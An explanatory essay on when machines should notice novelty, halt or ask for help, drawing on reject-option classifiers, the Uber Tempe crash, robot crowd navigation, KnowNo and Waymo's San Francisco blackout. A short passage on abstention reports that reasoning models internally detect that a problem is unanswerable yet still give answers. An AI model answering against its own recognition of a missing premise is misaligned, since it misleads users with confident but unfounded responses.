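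Elhafsi and colleagues roughly measured how well an object's unusual appearance predicts trouble. They simulated a robot arm that puts coloured blocks into bowls, and added either a harmless object or a misleading one, such as a spatula with a square purple head when the blocks were purple. An autoencoder, which flags images it reconstructs poorly, flagged 51 percent of the attempts with a misleading object and 24 percent of those with a harmless one. Unusual appearance therefore correlates with trouble, but relying on it can produce mostly false alarms. If 100 out of 10,000 new objects were misleading, the autoencoder would flag 51 of them along with 2,376 harmless ones. Only about 2 percent of its flags would be correct, and it would still miss nearly half of the misleading objects.

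Another way is to flag too much on purpose. If a car stops for everything unusual, it doesn't have to distinguish dangerous novelty from harmless novelty, and step C no longer applies. This reply is logically sound, but step A determines how much time the car loses. Suppose a car meets 50 unfamiliar things an hour, of which one in 10,000 is dangerous. If each stop lasts 30 seconds, the car spends 25 minutes of every hour stopped and makes one necessary stop every 200 hours on average.

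Lowering the threshold also works only if the score is related to the danger. Elhafsi and colleagues tried loose thresholds in a separate test of catching the object detector's mistakes. SCOD caught 80 percent of the mistakes with false alarms on 46 percent of correct observations, which is better than flagging at random despite the many false alarms. The Mahalanobis detector caught 39 percent with false alarms on 55 percent, which is worse than random. The language-model monitor caught only 9 percent with false alarms on 42 percent, so general knowledge about scenes did not help it detect when the object detector had misread one. Catching these mistakes requires a different check, and SCOD's check involves no understanding of the scene.

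A better objection to step C is that people can often tell they are lost long before they can find the way. A hiker who comes to a lake where the map shows a forest knows that something is wrong, even without knowing where they are. Sha's sorting program similarly relies on the fact that checking whether a list is sorted is easier than sorting it.

The asymmetry also applies to predicting harm. Let L(s, a) be the expected harm of taking action a in situation s. A planner with 20 possible manoeuvres has to find the one with the lowest harm. A detector that can trigger a halt only has to determine whether

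L(s, planned action) > L(s, halt).

Deciding whether to halt means comparing the expected harm of halting with that of the planned action, and a crude estimate is enough when the difference is large. If the expected harm of halting is 1, it is the better choice whether the planned action's expected harm is 5 or 50. On a freeway, where halting is also dangerous, the estimates have to be much more accurate.

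The hiker still needs a map and some ability to read it. In Dennett's terms, the surprise depends on an expectation, but the expectation can be about ordinary things. A car could predict that drivers will move into an open gap, and flag it when nobody does for ten seconds. It would then detect that something was wrong in the traffic break without any information about what highway patrols do. It could also flag traffic lights that travel down the road at 50 mph, because traffic lights normally stay where they are.

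Noticing novelty this way takes some understanding, but less than acting well does, so noticing doesn't require all the understanding that the strategy is meant to replace. The method raises false alarms when ordinary behaviour is hard to predict. For example, drivers may leave gaps open because they are about to turn off or are looking at their phones. It also fails when an expectation comes true for the wrong reason, as when a hiker in the wrong valley finds a lake just where the map shows one.

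Animals seem to show that noticing novelty can take little understanding. A rat that finds an unfamiliar food typically eats a little and waits before eating more. It doesn't need to know how poisons work, and if the food is safe, it has lost only part of a meal. So a simple aversion to novelty can be useful when false alarms do little harm and the animal detects the right kind of novelty, in this case an unfamiliar taste or smell.

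Rats evolved to respond to those signs, and many died in the process. An engineer would have to choose the signs in advance or learn them from accidents. Inherited responses can also be wrong for dangers that are new to the species. A hedgehog curls up when a car approaches, as it would for a fox, but this doesn't protect it from the car. Dennett gives the example of the Sphex wasp, which keeps repeating a routine check of its burrow when the check no longer serves a purpose.

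### How much understanding noticing takes

The circularity argument therefore holds for only some kinds of novelty. A machine needs no understanding when the novelty disturbs something it can measure directly and the same response is right whatever the cause. Examples include mud on a camera, a lost sensor signal and a broken rail. Objects that look very different from everything in the training data also qualify, if stopping for all of them is acceptable. The learnability theorems are also most favorable in these cases, because they allow reliable detection when a clear gap separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

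Noticing novelty takes some understanding when every object looks normal but something behaves oddly, as when traffic lights move, no driver enters a gap, or the car ahead leaves ruts in wet cement. The machine needs a model of how ordinary things behave that is good enough for most surprises to justify stopping. It doesn't have to explain the surprise or work out what to do beyond stopping. Machines can learn much of this from routine driving, which companies can record in large amounts.

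Noticing novelty takes as much understanding as acting well when objects look and behave normally and differ only in their purpose or consequences. The printed stop sign is an example, because a car that can recognize it as part of an advertisement has also determined that it should drive on. A police gap is another if the car arrives just as it opens and has no time to observe that other drivers are staying out. Flooded roads can also require this much understanding. The Waymo in San Antonio detected the water and drove on slowly, and judging that the water was too deep would have established both the danger and the right response.

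## When a halt is worth its cost

A machine that can estimate how sure it is still needs a rule for how sure it has to be before it acts. The standard rule comes from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, whom *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits with the underlying model of costs. Suppose that a wrong action costs 1, a right one costs nothing, and abstaining costs d. If the machine's best option has a probability p of being right, acting costs 1 − p on average. Acting is therefore cheaper than abstaining only if 1 − p < d, or

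p > 1 − d.

If a halt is a hundredth as bad as an error (d = 0.01), the machine's confidence must exceed 99 percent before it acts. If a halt is a fifth as bad (d = 0.2), 80 percent is enough. The table applies both thresholds to 10,000 invented decisions by a car whose confidence is always accurate.

| Confidence | Decisions | Errors if the car acts | Halts at d = 0.2? | Halts at d = 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
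| 99.9% | 9,000 | 9 | No | No |
| 98% | 600 | 12 | No | Yes |
| 95% | 240 | 12 | No | Yes |
| 85% | 100 | 15 | No | Yes |
| 60% | 60 | 24 | Yes | Yes |

The car halts 60 times under the looser threshold and 1,000 times under the stricter one, and the 940 extra halts prevent 39 errors. If a halt is a hundredth as bad as an error, the extra halts are together as bad as 9.4 errors, so the stricter threshold is better. If a halt is a fifth as bad, they are as bad as 188 errors, and the car would do better to use the looser threshold and accept the 39 errors.

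Coverage is the share of cases in which a system acts, and risk is the share of those actions that turn out wrong. In this example, a car that never halted would have 100 percent coverage and 0.72 percent risk. The looser threshold gives 99.4 percent coverage and 0.48 percent risk, and the stricter one gives 90 percent coverage and 0.10 percent risk. Moving the threshold improves one figure and worsens the other. To improve both, engineers need a model whose errors are concentrated in the cases where its confidence is low.

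An operator who can't estimate the cost of a halt can instead set a minimum accuracy or a maximum share of halts. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, describe methods that maximize coverage while keeping accuracy above a set level. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes methods that cap the share of halts and minimize the cost of errors within that cap. A cap is risky for a fleet because a storm or a power cut can make half the city unfamiliar to the cars in one evening, and those that had used up their allowance of halts would have to keep driving.

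Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If an error costs e instead of 1, the rule becomes p > 1 − d/e. Suppose a halt costs everyone involved a total of $5. The car then has to be more than 99 percent sure to risk a $500 scrape, and more than 99.9999 percent sure to risk a $5 million injury. Engineers would need millions of comparable cases to check whether the second confidence estimate is accurate.

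### Confidence in unfamiliar situations

Chow's rule works only if the machine's confidence is calibrated, so that when it is 90 percent confident, say, it is right 90 percent of the time. Charoenphakdee and colleagues warn that estimated probabilities can be unreliable in highly flexible models such as deep neural networks. When the probabilities contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off, according to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), which proposes a separate threshold for each class. If a car is overconfident about cyclists, for example, engineers can require more confidence before it acts on that label, but they can't do this for a class that is missing from their data.

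Engineers check calibration by comparing confidence with outcomes, but they have no outcomes yet for novel situations. Suppose the car in the table also meets 100 novel situations, and is 99.9 percent confident in all of them but right in only 60. All 100 pass the stricter threshold and produce 40 errors, compared with 9 from the 9,000 familiar decisions that pass. The risk rises from 0.10 to 0.54 percent, but a test on familiar data would still show perfect calibration. A higher threshold wouldn't help, because any threshold that stopped the car in the novel situations would also stop it in all 9,000 familiar ones.

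Real classifiers can be this overconfident, as Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifier was when given random noise. A separate novelty detector can force a halt however confident the classifier is, but then the reliability of the halts depends on how often the detector misses novel inputs or raises false alarms.

### Halting costs more in some places than in others

A fixed d suits software that sorts medical scans and passes the hard ones to a doctor, whose time costs about the same for each scan. For a vehicle, d varies from street to street. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost depend on the input x, so the rule becomes p > 1 − d(x).

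Suppose a car is 95 percent sure that it can safely go on. In an empty car park, where a halt delays only the passenger, d might be 0.001 and the car should stop. In front of a fire station, d might be 0.1 and the car should keep going. On a level crossing with a train approaching, d may exceed 1, and then the car should keep going however unsure it is about the road ahead. A halt can also be a benefit in itself. *Look Further* (2026), on robots in residential buildings, cites a study in which people rated stopping as the robot's most polite and most trusted behaviour.

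The harm a halt can do also depends on how long it lasts. If a fire station sends out an engine ten times a day, a car that blocks the exit for 30 seconds has about a 0.35 percent chance of being there when a call comes in. If the car waits ten minutes for help, the chance is about 7 percent. If the station doors are already opening, the chance is close to 100 percent, but the car can't tell from a map that they are opening.

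A varying cost also rules out a useful shortcut. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that when abstaining always costs 0.2, a system only has to determine whether p is above 0.8, so it doesn't matter whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. They train classifiers to test that threshold directly instead of estimating p. A car whose d ranges from 0.001 to 0.5 has to compare p with many different thresholds, so it more or less needs an estimate of p.

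Engineers could supply d(x) from a short list of places where stopping does more harm, such as fire stations, ambulance entrances, level crossings and tunnels. These places rarely move and are easy to find in public records. The car would check its position against the list and would not need to know what a fire engine is for.

Using the list to lower the confidence threshold would be a mistake in many of these places, because errors do more harm there too. A car outside a fire station may be unsure because firefighters are walking around it. If d and e both rise tenfold, d/e stays the same and so does the threshold. The list works better as a set of places where the car must not stop, so that it stops either before the station exit or past it. Human drivers already follow "keep clear" markings like this, often without knowing why the markings are there.

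The list fails when the harm from stopping isn't tied to a fixed place. A car that stops in a one-lane street with an ambulance behind it does as much harm as one that blocks the ambulance station, but the map shows an ordinary street. Detectors for sirens and flashing lights would cover many such cases. The car could also count the vehicles waiting behind it, since that number rises in most harmful halts, whatever their cause. But it rises only after the car has stopped, and it doesn't distinguish a neighbour driving someone to hospital from any other motorist. A list with a few such signals could therefore substitute for understanding at fixed sites and around emergency vehicles using sirens or lights. In the remaining cases, the car would have to judge who needs the road and how urgently.

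### The Tempe crash

Developers who worry about needless halts can also suppress them in software. Uber had done so in the test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. Herzberg, 49, was walking her bicycle across the street away from any crosswalk (KPBS, 2019). The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists how the software classified her after that.

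| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
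| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was moving sideways. Unknown objects had no goal, and the software predicted that they would stay where they were. Pedestrians had a goal only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, the software could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed for as long as it classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

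The software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required very hard or very sudden braking, 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, during which it was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber told investigators it added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. She had been looking down towards her phone, and the NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash, with Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

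After that second, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg within its braking limits. Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to soften a collision, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It hit her at about 39 mph.

The lost second probably mattered a lot. When the suppression began, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from impact. Tempe police determined that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Full braking at that moment might just have prevented the collision, though brakes take a fraction of a second to reach full force and Uber's software limited braking to 0.71 g. Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while it was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with that emergency braking on, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and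 hit at below 10 mph in the other three.

Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable, since a car that brakes violently for nothing can cause a crash behind it. But that danger comes from braking late and hard. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was still 74 metres from the point of impact, and braking at 3 metres per second squared, a firm but ordinary stop, would have halted it in 67 metres. Slowing down even earlier would have added a few seconds to the trip. There was reason to slow down, because the software's label for the object changed from vehicle to unknown object and back, which showed that it had failed to identify the object. A rule to slow down for such objects would work without identifying them. How many needless slowdowns it would cause depends on how often labels change this way on ordinary drives.

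Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object, and brakes as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

### The freezing robot problem

A planner can also give too much weight to what it doesn't know. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how a mobile robot in a busy enough crowd rates every path forward as unsafe and stands still, although a person would get through.

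Suppose a robot has to cross a hall 6 metres wide, and its uncertainty about each pedestrian's position grows by half a metre per second in every direction. Three seconds ahead, each pedestrian could be anywhere in a circle 3 metres across, so two people walking side by side block the entire hall in the robot's forecast. The robot stops and stays stopped as long as people keep coming.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that even perfect predictions of where people will walk are not enough to prevent a robot from freezing if it treats those predictions as fixed. When people approach shoulder to shoulder, the robot still finds no gap. As more people enter the same space, their paths fill the floor, and the robot's best remaining path keeps getting worse. The robot then freezes or makes a wide detour. In one cafeteria run, it hit a wall while trying to avoid everyone.

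People get through crowds because they make room for each other. Trautman's model therefore predicts the robot's path and everyone else's together. The probability of a set of paths is proportional to the product of the individual probabilities and an interaction term ψ. For each pair, at each moment, ψ contains the factor

1 − α exp(−r² / 2h²),

where r is the distance between the two, α is the strength of the effect and h sets the safety margin. With α = 0.99 and h = 0.5 metres, the factor is 0.01 when two paths meet, 0.40 at half a metre and 0.99 at a metre and a half. If two people approach with a narrow gap between them, the likeliest outcome is that each leans aside a little and the robot passes between them. The robot takes the first step of that joint plan, observes what people do, and calculates again.

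In the joint model, the robot expects people to cooperate, but if someone keeps walking straight at it, the observations come to outweigh that expectation and the robot goes around. Trautman rejects the simpler assumption that everyone will give way to the robot, because it would make the robot pushy and possibly dangerous.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested navigation planners over 488 runs in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, using a robot that wore a sun hat so that people would notice it. A planner that did not model human cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the most developed planner that did. At densities near one person per square metre, that cooperative planner did about as well as a human operator. A planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre. A team member had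 to stay within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how the crowd behaved.

A different threshold would not have fixed the planner that did not model cooperation. It overestimated the danger of every path that depended on someone stepping aside, including the safe ones. A looser threshold would also have sent it towards people who were not going to move. The planner lacked a small piece of understanding, that people make room for each other. Engineers could write this down in one line because people do it in much the same way everywhere.

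Later work mostly supports the diagnosis. *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory* (Trautman and Patel, 2020) reports that several groups reproduced the freezing and that cooperative models were commonplace by 2017. It also reports that simulated crowds can hide unsafe behaviour because simulated people yield too readily. One learned planner had no collisions in its developers' simulation, but 17 percent of its runs were unsafe when Trautman and Patel tested it on recordings of real pedestrians. This test may be too harsh, because recorded pedestrians can't make room for a robot.

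One result seems to point the other way. In *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023) gave a real robot a neural network that predicts how people move in response to each other. With cooperative pedestrians, its average error was 26 centimetres, compared with 39 for the assumption that each person keeps walking at a constant velocity. Yet the robot was no safer or faster with the better predictions. *Winding Through* (2021) had attributed freezing to the constant-velocity assumption because it ignores cooperation. The two findings are compatible if cooperation matters mainly in dense crowds. Poddar and colleagues had at most three people in 16 square metres, about 0.2 per square metre, so the robot could usually find a gap without anyone making room for it.

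Researchers are still trying to keep robots from freezing in crowds. *Finding the Easy Way Through* (Probst, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) builds a general assumption of cooperation into a planner that steers towards gaps early, though the path is usually slightly longer. *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) proposes another planner to prevent freezing. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations in dense crowds don't test densities beyond those used in development. It therefore remains unclear how these robots would cope with denser crowds.

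## Asking a person for help

A robot frozen in a crowd can wait for people to move, but a self-driving car that can't interpret an intersection may wait indefinitely unless someone tells it how to proceed. How much a machine can rely on such help depends partly on how many questions it has to ask before it can operate alone.

### How many questions a learner needs

In 2008, Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh introduced "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, in which a learner receives a series of inputs. For each one, it must either predict the answer to within a margin ε or output "I don't know". After outputting "I don't know", it sees the answer. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, all its predictions must be within the margin, and the number of "I don't know" outputs must stay below a fixed limit. An adversary may choose the inputs, so new ones may not resemble the old.

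Asking for help works well when a few answers determine all the others. Suppose a delivery robot has to predict how much energy a trip will use, which is a fixed amount per kilometre plus a fixed amount per metre climbed. The robot asks about a 2-kilometre trip with a 10-metre climb, then a 1-kilometre trip with a 30-metre climb. The answers give it two equations with two unknowns, so it can calculate the energy for every other trip. If the answers are exact, it never needs more than n questions to find n unknown amounts. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (2012) combines a KWIK learner for linear functions with other KWIK learners, so that a software agent can learn its rewards and the effects of its actions at the same time.

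Other classes require far too many questions. Suppose a car describes each scene by 20 yes-or-no features, and exactly one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations is dangerous. Learning that one combination is safe rules out only that combination, so a learner that must not be wrong may have to ask about 1,048,575 of them. Each additional feature doubles the number of combinations. A learner that predicted "safe" until it was wrong would make only one mistake, which is excellent by the usual standards of machine learning, but that mistake could cause a fatal crash.

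### Mentors and irreparable mistakes

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter describe an agent that can hand decisions to a mentor. The agent keeps many candidate models of the world, weighted by how well they fit its experience, and judges each plan by the worst result that any sufficiently plausible model predicts. Suppose three models have weights of 90, 9 and 1 percent, and predict that driving into a gap is worth 10, 8 and −1,000 respectively. An agent that considers only the first two models values the plan at 8, but a more pessimistic agent also considers the third, so it values the plan at −1,000 and rejects it.

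Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with a probability as close to 1 as its designers like, never cause an unprecedented event of a chosen complexity class. Roughly, these are events that a program with limited computing time could recognize. The designers don't have to define which events are bad. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as its mentor and defers to the mentor less and less often. However, the proof assumes that the true model is among the candidates, and the guarantee doesn't cover harms that have happened before. The agent is practical to compute only when the candidate models are very simple.

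*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), by Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell, deals with irreparable harm of any kind. Most online learning algorithms, they point out, try all possible behaviours to find out what works, which makes sense only if no single mistake is too costly. They measure success by the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round:

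μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

An agent that is 99.9 percent safe in each round has only a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 rounds safely. Plaut and his co-authors show that, in general, an agent must either keep asking its mentor at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless, an algorithm can ask in a shrinking share of rounds and become nearly as safe as the mentor.

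This result assumes that knowledge carries over between similar states. If the mentor has shown what to do in state s′, taking the same action in state s must reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between s and s′, where L is a constant. In the example with 20 features, changing a single feature can make a safe action fatal, so L would have to be too large for the assumption to be useful.

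The assumption also depends on how one measures distance. A gap that police are holding open may be very close to an ordinary gap when compared by pixels, so an agent that had asked about the ordinary one would drive into the police gap without asking again. As with the ugly duckling, somebody has to decide which features count. An agent that asks for help doesn't have to work out the right action itself, but it still needs a measure of similarity that separates cases requiring different actions.

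### How KnowNo decides when to ask

KnowNo, a system that Allen Ren and colleagues introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), applies the idea to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The robot proceeds as follows:

1. A language model writes a short list of candidate actions, including an option for "none of these".
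2. The model gives each candidate a probability of being the right one.
3. The robot keeps every candidate whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one candidate remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

Engineers set the threshold by conformal prediction, the method that FAIL-Detect uses to limit false alarms. They collect situations in which they know the right action and record the probability that the model gave that action in each. For example, with 19 situations and a target of 90 percent, they use the second-lowest of the 19 probabilities as the threshold. By the same reasoning as for FAIL-Detect, the probability that the model gives the right action in a twentieth situation has a 2 in 20 chance of falling below the threshold.

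Suppose the threshold is 0.15. If the model gives 0.50 to the plastic bowl, 0.38 to the metal one and less than 0.10 to each other option, only the two bowls are above the threshold, and the robot asks which one to use. If the instruction had mentioned the plastic bowl, the model might have given it 0.94, and the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

KnowNo guarantees that the set contains the right action in at least 90 percent of situations. If the person always chooses correctly from the set, the robot does the right thing at least that often. In a ten-step task, 90 percent success at each step could mean only 35 percent for the whole task, so KnowNo can also calibrate on entire sequences of steps.

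The guarantee no longer holds when new situations differ from those used for calibration. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the model might give 0.95 confidence to the wrong bowl, and the robot would microwave it without asking. Average coverage may barely fall even when such failures are common in novel situations. Suppose 5 percent of situations are novel and the set contains the right action in only 40 percent of those. Coverage then falls from 90 to 87.5 percent, although the set omits the right action in most of the novel situations. Engineers can correct for a known change by giving more weight to the kinds of situation that have become more common, but they can't do this for a kind that is missing from their data. KnowNo is therefore good at detecting ambiguous instructions in familiar surroundings but much less dependable in new ones.

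### Whether language models abstain

KnowNo applies a fixed rule to the language model's probabilities. A chatbot or a coding agent often has no such rule, so whether it stops depends on what the model has learned to do. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline to answer definitively, including questions with no known answer, missing information or a false premise. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Fine-tuning for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24 percent on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training focuses on.

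The models may have detected the problem without acting on it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but often try to answer the unsolvable ones anyway. For example, a model given a train's departure time and the distance to its destination, but not its speed, might detect that something is missing and still give an arrival time. Similarly, the car in the San Antonio flood detected the water and drove on.

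A likely cause is how training rewards answers. If a correct answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing never scores worse than abstaining. By Chow's rule, a model trained this way should always answer. Changing the reward is easier than teaching a model to recognize what it doesn't know, so this failure is probably easier to correct than most detection failures. Both studies date from mid-2025, and language models have changed a great deal since then.

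A coding agent that stops to ask for help usually leaves its files unchanged, so its user loses only time, but a robotaxi may hold up traffic at an intersection while it waits for an answer.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat intersections with dark signals as four-way stops, where drivers take turns. But the cars sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that they could go, and waited for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the company introduced these checks during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution" and that they had worked in smaller outages.

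Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a timeline of the power outage. Some traffic signals were out by noon, but for several hours the cars had no notable difficulty with them. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., the cars' confirmation requests rose far above normal, and replies slowed down. Some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for an answer and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back. It resumed service the next day except where the power was still out.

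At first, outside specialists quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, considered that possibility but also suggested that the company might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests when there were more than its staff could handle. He noticed that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so a helper might have to free particular cars first. In its own account, Waymo confirms the backlog but doesn't explain how it prioritized requests.

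The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo. Waymo's filing reports that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and together recorded 1,593 stoppages of two minutes or more, about two per car. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, also reports nearly 1,600 stoppages. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, instead describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is more than the number of Waymo cars in the area.

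Besides the backlog, that number includes stops in ordinary congestion and away from dark signals. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96 percent of the stoppages, and people had to retrieve them after the rest. This fits SFCTA's figure of at least 63 manual retrievals, which is just under 4 percent of 1,593. Waymo at first refused to give regulators the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported.

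A small share of the stops did serious harm. SFCTA reports that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited 53 minutes for an answer, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The hotline was meant to help when a stopped car was in the way, but the power cut had overloaded it too.

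### Why the backlog grew so quickly

The arithmetic of queues explains how a service can cope for hours and then stall. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once an hour, and each request takes a helper one minute. That makes 800 minutes of work an hour, which keeps about 13 helpers busy on average. Requests sometimes bunch together, so the company employs 20. If the cars ask independently of each other, only about 6 percent of requests have to wait, and those wait about nine seconds on average.

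Now the power fails, and every car needs help every four minutes. The same 800 cars would keep 200 helpers busy. With only h helpers, the fleet gets h answers a minute, so each car gets one every 800/h minutes. It spends three of those minutes driving and one with a helper, and waits for the rest:

average wait = 800/h − 4 minutes.

| Helpers | Average wait | Cars waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|
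| 20 | 36 minutes | 720 |
| 40 | 16 minutes | 640 |
| 70 | 7 minutes | 520 |
| 100 | 4 minutes | 400 |

Even with twice the normal staff, four in five cars would be stopped in the road waiting for an answer. Waits also grow abruptly as cars ask for help more often. With 20 helpers, cars wait seconds when each asks every 45 minutes, but ten minutes when each asks every 30 minutes.

The normal staffing in the example is close to Waymo's. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or about 19 for 800. Even if all 70 had dropped their other work to help one city, 520 of the example's cars would still have been waiting. The real surge was much milder, since Waymo's cars averaged two long stops each in 11 hours. Waymo has not published how many requests it received or how long they took.

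As a fleet grows, it needs a smaller proportion of spare helpers to handle independent requests. In the example, the number of cars needing help at any moment varies around 13 with a standard deviation of nearly 4, so two standard deviations of spare capacity requires 55 percent more helpers than the average. For a fleet of 80,000 cars, the average is 1,333 and the standard deviation about 37, so the same margin requires only about 5 percent more. A growing company can safely reduce its proportion of spare helpers as long as its cars run into trouble separately. When one cause affects them all, the extra work grows in proportion to the fleet, and a company that has made this reduction is less able to absorb it.

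The formal results on asking don't cover this problem, because they limit how often one agent has to ask over its lifetime and assume that somebody answers each question before the next decision is due. Even if each car in a fleet rarely asked, all of them could ask in the same ten minutes.

### Letting the cars decide

Waymo's main remedy lets its staff mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context about the dark signals and reduces their requests for confirmation. Wang quotes Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, as saying that in such an outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance." The company also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

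Because the same blackout stopped all the cars waiting at dark signals, their requests were essentially the same, and one person could answer them all by marking the blackout. If this removed 19 out of 20 requests in the queue example, the 800 cars would need about 10 helpers instead of 200. Hiring enough people for the surge would mean paying nearly all of them to sit idle on ordinary days.

In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings argues that the federal government should make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Backup staff would be useful when cars need help with different problems, as they might after an earthquake that blocked each street differently. But an earthquake can also bring down the mobile network, and then even a large staff could not reach the cars. Philip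 Koopman wants regulators to require proof that companies can handle an earthquake properly.

Letting the cars decide is reasonable for dark signals because the right response is usually known and most crossings had already gone well. But it removes a check. Police were directing traffic at some intersections that night, so a car there had to follow the officer instead of treating the intersection as a four-way stop. If the instruction sent to the fleet is wrong for some intersections, every car that reaches them may make the same mistake.

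Individual answers can be wrong too. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, describes a federal investigation that found a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But a car that asks for help because it can't tell what to do may not recognize a bad answer, and if it rejects too many good answers, it stays where it is. All seven companies Markey asked refused to disclose how often their cars need help, so outsiders can't estimate how common either problem is.

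The report from Markey's office also criticizes delays in the connection, which Waymo puts at a median of 150 milliseconds one way for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Such delays could matter while a car is moving, but once it has stopped they are negligible compared with waiting several minutes for someone to become free.

The blackout remedy covers only one kind of shared novelty. On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, and several Waymos blocked intersections because they could not or would not drive through the water, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets* (2026). It isn't clear whether they were waiting for remote advice. A general instruction for flooded streets would have been harder to write than one for dark signals, because the right action depended on how deep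 the water was in each street. Waymo paused service in the city at about 11 a.m. and planned to resume when the roads and the forecast had improved.

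## What counts as a safe stop

A car that stops short of a flooded street avoids the water but may block an intersection. Whether that stop counts as safe depends on the definition, and the usual one requires little. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition". A person or the automated system may bring the vehicle to this condition after performing the fallback, "in order to reduce the risk of a crash" when the trip cannot or should not continue.

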